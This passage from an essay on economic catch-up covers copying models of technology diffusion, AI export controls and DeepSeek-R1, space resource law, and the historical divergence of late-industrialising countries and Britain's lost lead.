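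Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) adds a reason to doubt that the leader would keep what its colonists took. In his model, colonists compete to reach new places, and those that spread fastest come to dominate the frontier. They do this by using what they find to launch more colonists, so little may be left for those who arrive later. A home government can't restrain them from many light years away. The late starter is still shut out, but the benefit goes to the fastest-spreading colonists, and the country that sent the first ones may gain very little.

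### What space law would prevent

On paper, the Outer Space Treaty rules out Davidson's scenario. Under its second article, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty is much less clear about using resources without claiming territory. The United States has let companies own what they extract in space since 2015, and Luxembourg has since 2017. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and several partners announced in 2020, state that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A leader could perhaps fill the best orbits around the sun with collectors without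 claiming to own the orbits. The equatorial states objected to the same kind of occupation in 1976, on a far smaller scale.

*The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* reassures late starters that the UN committee on outer space decides by consensus and that the ITU manages the spectrum. Consensus stops the leading powers from writing new rules without the others, but it also lets any one of them block a rule that would reserve resources for late starters. A country may also leave the treaty a year after giving notice.

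Current rule-making deals with narrower problems. In November 2026 the ITU's members adopted their first top-level resolution on radio spectrum for the Moon, for which ten countries have already submitted filings, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026). A conference in 2027 will revise the binding radio rules, and about 80 per cent of its agenda concerns space, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). These talks are about interference between signals, not about how to divide up energy, materials or places to put collectors.

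Companies may not wait for such a division. SpaceX plans a network of AI data centres in low orbit, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has spoken of a million spacecraft. *A vision of the future* reports that he has also set a target of more than 10,000 launches a year by 2030. The company's annual record is 165. These targets deserve scepticism, but even a tenth of the planned network would contain several times as many spacecraft as are now in orbit.

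Judging by the satellite rules, a fairer way to divide the solar system might include reserved shares that don't decay while their owners wait, deadlines that cancel unused claims, and licences that expire even when the holder is using them. Expiring licences would most help a late starter that grows faster, because they free up parts of a resource that has already been fully allocated. Countries would have to agree on them early, since a leader that held 90 per cent of the solar system would have little reason to give any of it back.

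## Can late starters catch up by copying?

A late starter that copies the leader doesn't have to rediscover what the leader has already found, so copying can keep it from falling ever further behind. But copying alone doesn't let it catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader advances fast enough, the late starter may keep losing ground forever, even if it copies as quickly as it can.

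The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described the advantages of backwardness in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). A country that industrialises late can adopt the newest methods without paying for the failed experiments behind them, and it has less old equipment to replace. For example, a country that builds its first telephone network today can go straight to mobile phones. Gerschenkron didn't think the benefit was automatic, because someone still has to raise the money for the new industries.

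Most of the world depends far more on copying than on invention. Comin and Mestieri (2014) observe that most companies in the great majority of countries are well behind the technology frontier, the best technology in use anywhere. When these companies upgrade, their main concern is acquiring better technology that already exists.

A follower (a late starter that copies) can therefore grow faster than the leader, but this growth advantage shrinks as the gap between them narrows. Where the follower ends up relative to the leader depends on how strongly a given gap speeds up the follower's growth.

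### Two models of copying

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model. Let A be the leader's level of technology and B the follower's. The leader grows at rate g₂, and the follower would grow at rate g₁ from its own inventions alone. Copying adds to this:

follower's growth rate = g₁ + c(A/B − 1)

Here c is the copying rate. If the two are level, A/B is 1 and copying adds nothing. If the leader is twice as advanced, copying adds c, and if it is ten times as advanced, copying adds 9c. The pull towards the frontier has no upper limit, so the follower always ends up growing as fast as the leader. The ratio gap then stays at:

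A/B = 1 + (g₂ − g₁)/c

If the leader grows at 3 per cent, the follower's own growth is 1 per cent and the copying rate is 4 per cent, the follower settles at two thirds of the leader's level, however far behind it began.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a version in which the pull has a cap. They published the final version of the study in 2005. The capped model is called logistic, because a follower that catches up in it traces an S-curve:

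follower's growth rate = g₁ + c(1 − B/A)

Copying can now add at most c, even for a follower with almost no modern technology. If the follower can keep up at all, it settles at this fraction of the frontier:

B/A = 1 − (g₂ − g₁)/c

With the same numbers, that is half the frontier. But if the leader's growth rises to 10 per cent, the same follower falls further behind every year, because its own growth plus the most that copying can add comes to only 5 per cent. If it starts at half the frontier, it is down to about a twelfth after thirty years, even though its total growth has risen from 3 per cent to 4.7 per cent. The table shows the final ratio gap for several rates of frontier growth.

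| Leader's growth | Final ratio gap, no cap | Final ratio gap, capped |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4% | 1.75 | 4 |
| 5% | 2 | Widens for ever |
| 10% | 3.25 | Widens for ever |

Faster growth at the frontier can therefore turn catch-up into divergence, but only if copying doesn't speed up too. If the leader's growth, the follower's own growth and the copying rate all tripled, the follower would stay at half the frontier. If the leader's growth rose to 10 per cent and the follower's own growth stayed at 1, the copying rate would have to rise from 4 to 18 per cent to keep the follower at half the frontier. A technology such as AI could speed up discovery and copying by very different amounts, so its effect on the follower's relative position depends on both.

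Copying doesn't completely close the gap in either model. The follower reaches the frontier only if its own growth matches the leader's, and it can overtake the leader only if its own growth is higher.

The models differ most for countries that are very far behind. With the original numbers and no cap, a follower at a tenth of the frontier grows at 37 per cent a year and reaches a quarter of the frontier after 5 years. With the cap, it grows at 4.6 per cent a year and takes 69 years. Benhabib and Spiegel trace the difference to the cost of copying. The pull is uncapped if copying becomes almost free for the most backward countries because they have so much to choose from, and capped if every copy has some minimum cost. A minimum cost seems more realistic, because a factory without reliable electricity can't use computer-controlled machine tools, however many designs are available.

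### Which countries were too far behind?

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They assumed that education raises both a country's own growth and its copying rate, and took the United States as the leader. Their equation contained both models as special cases, and the results supported the capped one. But the estimate was imprecise, and in some versions they couldn't statistically rule out the uncapped model.

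In their preferred version, a country's adults over 25 needed to average at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for the country to gain on the United States in productivity. Other versions put the threshold between 1.29 and 2.75 years. Of the 27 countries below 1.78, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. More than three quarters of the other countries in the sample gained on the United States.

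The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Botswana's adults averaged 1.46 years of schooling in 1960, yet its productivity grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than America's. Benhabib and Spiegel don't present the comparison as a formal test, and they had estimated the threshold from the same growth figures. Schooling may also partly stand in for peace, health or good government. When they allowed for geography, life expectancy and openness to trade, they still found evidence of catch-up, but education's direct effect on growth became less certain.

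By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, to 1.95 years, because Americans had become better educated and the model therefore predicted faster growth at the frontier. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. None of the four had more than 15 per cent of American productivity, while the sample averaged about 44 per cent. A country above the threshold could catch up in productivity and still have a low income if it didn't attract enough investment in buildings and machines.

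Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, also found a threshold when studying American multinational companies in 40 countries between 1966 and 1994. The technology these companies brought raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and a host country needed a minimum level of education and skills to benefit.

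### How long can a leader afford to stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applied a similar model to AI. He wanted to know how long a leading country could pause its AI development before a rival overtook it, as part of a study of agreements between the two. If research speeds are constant, the follower's capability rises each month by:

a + δG

The symbols mean the following:

- G is the capability gap, the leader's level minus the follower's. Gan's scale runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
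- a is the follower's own research speed, the progress it would make each month without copying.
- δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower reaches it after T months:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If the leader instead continues at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards a resting gap:

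resting gap = (v − a)/δ

If v is less than a, this is negative, and the follower eventually overtakes.

In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the time lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. If research speeds are constant, these two figures imply that u is about 3.9, so copying provides about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first.

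If one step is the leader's normal monthly progress, the follower is six steps behind and also advances one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Six months after the leader halts, the follower is still 1.9 steps behind and advances less than half a step a month. It needs another six months to catch up.

A leader that slows to half a step a month would eventually be 2.2 steps ahead, or four and a half months at its new pace. If it slowed below 0.2 steps a month, the follower would overtake it. If it doubled its pace to two steps a month, the gap would settle at 13.5 steps, but the time lag would be only 6.8 months. No matter how fast the leader goes, the follower ends up less than 1/δ months behind, or about seven and a half months with these numbers.

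That reassuring result for followers depends on the assumption, also made in Nelson and Phelps's model, that copying closes a fixed share of the absolute gap however large the gap gets. If followers find it harder to copy systems far beyond their own, Gan's equation overstates their prospects.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up are also assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, and fitted a and δ to reproduce them. The implied role of copying is sensitive to these assumptions. With a four-month lag, copying would provide 94 per cent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt, compared with 58 per cent with an eight-month lag.

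In his fuller model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the time a follower needs to catch up depends heavily on its computing power. The follower does its own research at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

A leader can therefore try to slow either of the follower's sources of progress. Secrecy mainly reduces δ, while restricting chip supply mainly reduces a. In the constant-speed example, halving either one lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over 16.

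### Skills, suitable technology and complex weapons

A technology can be public and still be useless to a country that lacks the equipment and skills to use it. In 1998 the economists Susanto Basu and David Weil argued that new technology often suits only countries whose mix of capital and labour is similar to that of the country where it was developed. Better software for driverless harvesters, for instance, doesn't help a farm where people harvest by hand. Countries may then form "convergence clubs", whose members become more alike while the gap between rich and poor clubs remains. In Benhabib and Spiegel's account of the argument, a country can leave the poorer club by investing in machines and education so that it can use the most advanced technology.

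AI could lower the skills barrier if the leader sells its AI systems abroad. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson imagines workers in German factories using instructions from American AI systems to build new robots with existing machines. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects much of the new physical technology to be made abroad even if America leads in AI. That would help countries like Germany more than countries with few factories.

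Advanced weapons are especially hard to copy, even for a large industrial country. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was still struggling to build fighter aircraft to match America's, despite globalisation and large-scale computer espionage.

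Complexity makes copying harder because small errors add up. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the machine works about 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 such parts, it works only 37 per cent of the time. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), drawing on the same research, notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A copier that knows the design still has to learn to make every part almost perfectly.

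Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) concludes that stolen designs help, but a country still needs its own industrial base and a long, expensive process of trial and error.

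The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many of the weapons that spread between countries are much easier to master than a stealth fighter. A follower that can't match the leader's best aircraft might still copy enough simpler weapons to deter an attack. The argument it objects to therefore shows that a lead in the most complex systems can last, but not that a lead in military power will.

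### DeepSeek-R1 and the difficulty of secrecy

AI research can spread much faster. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The announcement included a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computation to answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. According to Davidson, DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them, and OpenAI's announcement alone had made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that knows an approach works can concentrate on it and avoid many failed attempts.

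DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without knowing how to train one. Once the weights are published, nobody can take them back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Chinese regulations give no power to recall copies held abroad, and that American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. A follower that releases its weights therefore spreads the technology to later starters.

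A leader would find it difficult to keep such advances secret. Davidson points out that a company that sells access to its AI lets other countries train their own models on its output. Stopping spies and hackers is also hard, and he thinks it unrealistic to keep a rival from getting even one chip or robot to take apart. The leader's government would also have to block sales that its own companies are competing to make. The United States has in some ways done the opposite by supporting models with published weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

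DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence that any country could catch up in AI. DeepSeek already had skilled researchers and many advanced chips, so it was well above any threshold of the kind Benhabib and Spiegel describe. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that R1 and an earlier model, V3, relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the first American export controls. The United States restricted the H800 too in 2023. R1 therefore shows that a follower can do a lot with slightly weaker chips, but it doesn't show what a follower could do without a supply of good ones.

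Chips, like fighter aircraft, are harder to copy than published software. Davidson notes that no country can make the most advanced chips alone, because the essential steps take place in several countries. Replacing just the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, would mean rediscovering decades of progress. A leader that wants to slow a follower's AI therefore has a better chance of controlling chips than ideas.

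### Export controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Since then it has changed direction several times:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before its main obligations took effect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts.
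- In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- In January 2026 it opened the way for exports of the more powerful H200. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse such exports, but now judged them case by case.
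- On 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. The rule also covers companies from other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran.

The November rule responds to a large gap in the earlier ones, which often let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad when they couldn't import them. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips into China through intermediaries. The effect of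 the new rule will depend largely on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*.

Legal chip sales to China are small, even where the government has approved them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But in July a senior American official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related products to China under licence, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

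The effect on Chinese AI is much less clear. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* concludes that the controls made development more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese companies responded with more efficient models and software. That doesn't measure how much better their models would have been with unrestricted chips. The policy has changed so often, and there have been so many ways around it, that its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened.

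A fixed export limit on chip performance should hurt a follower more over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in the performance of Nvidia's chips and examines the gap that export controls could create. If the best chips double in performance and the export limit stays the same, the ratio between the performance the leader and the follower can buy doubles too. This may not hold if the follower can make better chips at home, or if the leader relaxes the limit, as the United States did for the H200.

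Controls on the models themselves can harm the leader. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an official letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could receive the American company Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

Nvidia long argued that selling chips to China would keep the country dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on American chips and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. Both could be partly right, since a ban gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, even if the government would have supported the industry anyway. If that industry eventually matches Nvidia, export controls will have delayed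 China for a while, but the United States will have lost its best means of slowing it down further.

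## What happened to countries that industrialised late, and to the early leaders?

Most countries that industrialised late fell further behind the leaders for well over a century, although a few caught up very fast. Britain industrialised first but lost its lead to two larger countries.

### The Great Divergence

For most of history, countries grew at similarly slow rates. After the Industrial Revolution, the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. (The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could bring a second one.)

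The economist Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at about 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870, when it had only 2.5 per cent of the world's people. Its share of world manufacturing rose much more, from 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Over the same period, China's share fell from 33 to 12.5 per cent, and the Indian subcontinent's from about 25 to 3 per cent.

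The leaders also used their advantage to take land, which is in fixed supply. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy reports that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Most colonies in Asia and Africa became independent within about sixty years. But where settlers had displaced the earlier population, as in North America and Australia, their descendants kept the land.

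The income gap between Britain and Mali widened from about fivefold in 1800 to about 25-fold today, even though their annual growth rates differed by only about 0.7 percentage points. The blog ChatGDP, which makes this comparison, gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for 1800 because that figure is a regional estimate. Today's figure adjusts for Mali's lower prices, but at market exchange rates the gap is 45- to 50-fold.

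Historical income data mostly don't exist for the poorest countries, so Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, measured the divergence without them. He argued that income per person can't have been below about $250 a year anywhere in 1870 (in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power). Nobody has observed a country living on less for long. At that income, people would get only about 1,600 calories a day, a level rarely recorded outside famines and wars, and child mortality would be too high for the population to sustain itself.

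American income per person rose almost ninefold between 1870 and 1990, from $2,063 to $18,054. Chad's was $399 in 1990. If Chad's income had grown as fast as America's since 1870, it would have started at about $46 per person, far below what people need to survive, so it must have grown more slowly.

Assuming the poorest country was at the floor in 1870, the income ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose from 8.7 that year to 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990. This is a cautious estimate of the increase, because if the poorest country was above the floor, the 1870 ratio was smaller and has grown by more. These figures compare only the extremes, while the ratio between 17 rich industrial countries and the average of all the others rose less, from 2.4 to 4.5.

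Early income gaps are also less certain than they look. Maddison worked backwards from recent incomes, using estimates of past growth. *Purchasing Power Disparity before 1914* instead compares prices from the period and gets different results. This is partly because merchants didn't yet ship everyday goods over long distances, so their prices varied widely between continents.

Growth in the United States, the leader, was close to exponential. Pritchett fitted a constant growth rate to American income per person from 1870 to 1929, and it predicts the 1994 level to within 10 per cent. Late starters' incomes did not stay a constant fraction of American income. Among the 17 rich countries, the poorer ones generally grew faster, so their incomes converged. Pritchett warns that this is almost true by definition, since a list of countries that are rich today leaves out countries like Argentina,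 which was once fairly rich but then grew slowly. Most countries outside the list fell further behind.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan began to industrialise after 1868, when reformers took power in the Meiji Restoration. In 1870 its income per person was 30 per cent of America's. Pritchett's growth rates imply that the figure was only about 35 per cent in 1960, after ninety years of industrial growth and a ruinous war. Over the next twenty years Japan grew at 6.3 per cent a year and the United States at 2.5 per cent, which raised it to about 72 per cent.

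Japan then stopped catching up before it reached America's level. Its income per person peaked at somewhat over 80 per cent of America's around 1990 and has since fallen to a little over 60 per cent. This fits the earlier models of copying, in which a follower settles below the leader unless it innovates as fast as the leader does.

South Korea started much further back, at roughly a tenth of American income in 1960. Its income per person then grew by 6.9 per cent a year until 1992, according to Pritchett, and by then was about 40 per cent of America's. It is now around two thirds. At South Korea's rate, income doubles in a little over ten years, while income in Britain, the first country to industrialise, took about 65 years to double at its average rate between 1870 and 1960.

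China's income per person grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 1870 and 1960, about a third of the American rate, so it fell far behind. After market reforms began in 1978, growth rose to 6.5 per cent a year between 1980 and 1994. China's income per person has risen from between 2 and 5 per cent of America's in 1978, depending on the data, to about 30 per cent. Because China has four times as many people, its total output at Chinese prices already exceeds America's. A late starter can therefore match the leader's total resources while its people are still much poorer.

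These countries did much more than copy technology. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), the economist Alwyn Young found that most of the growth in South Korea and its fast-growing neighbours came from more workers, more schooling and much more machinery. South Korea's productivity grew by a respectable 1.7 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990, but this was a small part of its total growth. Governments therefore had to get people to save and invest enormous amounts, which may explain why so few other countries have done the same.

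Pritchett calculated that no country could have grown faster than 4.2 per cent a year from 1870 to 1960, since that rate would have taken it from the $250 floor to the American level. Between 1960 and 1990, 11 of 108 developing countries grew faster than that. But 40 grew by less than 1 per cent a year, and 16 of those became poorer. A small minority benefited from the advantages of backwardness that Gerschenkron described.

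### Have poor countries been catching up since the 1990s?

In the 1990s economists agreed that poor countries were not, on average, growing faster than rich ones. Two groups of researchers then tested this again with newer data.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, compared countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years. Incomes diverged at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 1.6 percentage points faster on average. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s but slowest afterwards, while growth sped up in each of the other three quarters.

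Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also date the change to the mid-1990s and attribute it mainly to faster growth in poorer countries. Incomes shrank in 42 per cent of low-income countries in the 1980s, but in 16 per cent in the 2010s. Middle-income countries did best, which counts against the popular idea of a trap that stops countries at middle income.

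Patel and colleagues use India as an example. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. To produce the fall since 1990, India's income per person would have had to grow about 4.5 percentage points a year faster than America's. The two countries' own growth figures show a smaller difference, so part of the fall probably comes from changes in how statisticians compare prices.

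The average pace is very slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its current income and the level it is heading for. The gap is measured in logarithms, so a sixteenfold gap would shrink to fourfold in that time.

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, a reply to Kremer and colleagues, argue that the change is a statistical illusion. Countries differ in lasting ways, such as their institutions, and each may be heading for a different income level. A regression that ignores this cannot separate how fast countries approach their own levels from how far apart those levels are. Acemoglu and Molina let each country have its own level (a "fixed effect") and find that 88 per cent of countries were converging towards it. The speed of convergence hardly changed from decade to decade, but the error caused by leaving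 out the fixed effects changed.

Kremer and colleagues reply that fixed effects remove the differences that matter. When the effects are allowed to vary by decade, they have themselves converged since the 1990s.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose a country has a twentieth of American income and is heading for a tenth. On Acemoglu and Molina's definition it is converging, but it will never catch up. The simple comparison is more useful for a question about relative power, because it shows whether poor countries are gaining on rich ones. Acemoglu and Molina's criticism matters more for predictions. If the income levels that countries are heading for remain far apart, a couple of good decades don't mean the gap will keep closing.

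The choice of dates matters too. Kremer and colleagues note that Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou found no convergence when measuring growth from 1960 onwards. Kremer's team concede that the later convergence might be temporary, perhaps caused by high commodity prices, though it remains when they exclude countries rich in natural resources. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, an economist's teaching page that reruns the tests, finds divergence from 1960 to 2000 and then convergence at 0.36 per cent a year up to 2019.

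More recent data suggest that the catch-up has stalled. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester tracks inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same income and approaches 1 when one country has all the income. With each country counted equally, the coefficient fell from around 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. Apricitas' *Low-Income Countries are Falling Behind* reports that the poorest countries have grown more slowly than the richest over the last four years, although China and India have still grown faster than the United States. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2026) have since published an article titled *We Were Wrong About Convergence*.

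### Technologies that arrive but stay scarce

In the simplest picture, a late starter follows the leader's path a fixed number of years behind. Comin and Mestieri tested something close to this in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). They followed 25 technologies, from the mechanical spindle to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries.

Comin and Mestieri plotted how much each country used each technology over time, relative to its income. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but some sit further to the right because the technology arrived later, a delay they call the adoption lag. Some also sit lower because the country uses the technology less even in the long run, which they call lower intensity of use. For example, a country might get its first telephones only five years after the leader but still have only a quarter of the lines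 expected for its income.

The average lag between invention and adoption was 42 years, but it fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. It fell fastest outside the West, while the gap between Western and other countries in how intensively they used new technologies widened. The table gives the estimated trends for technologies invented in three different years.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level |
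|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Poor countries fell behind in the nineteenth century largely because new technology reached them decades late. In the twentieth, it reached them sooner, but they used less of it than rich countries did. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet arrived in developing countries only a few years after rich ones. But smartphones then took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, according to ChatGDP, even though they are cheap compared with factory machinery.

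Incomes in Western countries were 1.9 times those in other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model of growth, their two trends alone widened this gap by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase.

A fixed delay can't explain a sevenfold income gap. If the leader grows by 2 per cent a year, a country 42 years behind has a bit less than half its income. A sevenfold gap would require a delay of about 99 years, yet recent technologies arrive only a few years late. Late starters as a group have therefore not been following the leader's path some years behind. Many have moved onto a lower path, where they have every technology the leader has, but only a little of each.

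The estimates are limited because Comin and Mestieri inferred the lags from the shape of the curves and discarded about a third of the cases as implausible or imprecise. They also don't try to explain why poor countries use technologies less. Possible reasons include a lack of roads, expensive credit, powerful groups that block new methods, and weak demand for what the technology produces.

### How Britain lost its lead

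Britain's share of world output stopped rising around 1870. Maddison estimates that between 1870 and 1913 the British economy grew by 1.9 per cent a year, the German economy by 2.8 per cent and the American economy by 3.9 per cent.

The American economy was already about as large as Britain's in 1870 and passed it almost immediately. Britain's economy was then about 1.4 times as large as Germany's, but Germany's grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster. The earlier formula therefore gives a catch-up time of about 37 years, which would be around 1907. Germany passed Britain shortly before the First World War.

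The United States and Germany overtook Britain for different reasons. About 1.2 percentage points of the 2-point difference between American and British growth came from faster population growth, as millions of immigrants settled the continent. Most of Germany's advantage over Britain came from faster growth in output per person, so Germany is a better example of a late starter that gained by industrialising. In income per person, the United States passed Britain only in the early 1900s, and Germany was still behind in 1913.

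Kennedy's book gives figures for both industry and military strength. He takes the manufacturing shares from Bairoch.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 13.6% | 14.8% | 32.0% |
| Steel output, 1913 (million tons) | 7.7 | 17.6 | 31.8 |
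| Warship tonnage, 1880 | 650,000 | 88,000 | 169,000 |
| Warship tonnage, 1914 | 2,714,000 | 1,305,000 | 985,000 |
| Soldiers and sailors, 1914 | 532,000 | 891,000 | 164,000 |

Military power followed industrial power slowly and unevenly. In 1914 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain but had less than half its warship tonnage, up from about a seventh in 1880. The United States had well over twice Britain's manufacturing output but only about a third of its warship tonnage, because it had chosen not to arm. A country can thus keep its military lead for decades after another overtakes it in industry, especially if the other has little wish to fight.

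Three well-known books explain why such changes keep happening. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a country's power rises steeply while it industrialises and then levels off. Countries industrialise at different times, so the early ones have a temporary advantage, even over countries with far more people. Once every country has industrialised, population matters most. Organski therefore expected China, then one of the poorest countries in the world, to become the most powerful.

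His theory resembles the earlier case in which each actor has its own ceiling, and a late starter with a higher ceiling wins in the end. It fits America and China well. It says less about India, which has had an enormous population throughout and has industrialised only slowly, or about how long "temporary" may last. (Organski is best known for his claim about when overtaking leads to war.)

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) puts more weight on the disadvantages of being first. A dominant state expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. After that, the cost of defending what it holds tends to grow faster than its economy, its citizens consume more and invest less, and its technology spreads to rivals who don't carry the same burdens. Britain fits part of this description, since its investors financed railways in the United States and its engineers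 and machines helped equip its competitors' factories.

Kennedy's explanation overlaps with Gilpin's. He argues that economies grow at uneven rates, that military power follows economic strength after a delay, and that leading powers tend towards "imperial overstretch", taking on more commitments than their economies can support. Uneven growth is easy to document, but overstretch is harder to see in Britain before 1914, when defence took only about 3 per cent of national income. Britain's economy grew more slowly than Germany's for other reasons. Kennedy also expected the United States to decline relative to other countries, but its share of world output at market exchange rates is still roughly a quarter, not far below what it was when he wrote.

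Shocks did less lasting damage than simple exponential growth would predict. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler compared countries' output after the two world wars with their pre-war trends. They found that the losers returned to trend within about 15 to 20 years, and called this the Phoenix factor. Bombing destroys buildings and machines but leaves most of a country's skills and knowledge, so the country can rebuild much faster than it first grew.

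### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity, than on being first in a new industry. Many histories of how one country overtakes another take the opposite view. They hold that a country rises because it is first in a fast-growing sector, such as cotton in Britain or chemicals in Germany, and earns large profits before others can enter.

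These technologies raise productivity only after firms have reorganised around them, which takes decades. Electric motors, for instance, took forty years to become dominant in American factories, according to ChatGDP. A few years' head start in inventing such a technology therefore matters much less than how quickly ordinary firms learn to use it.

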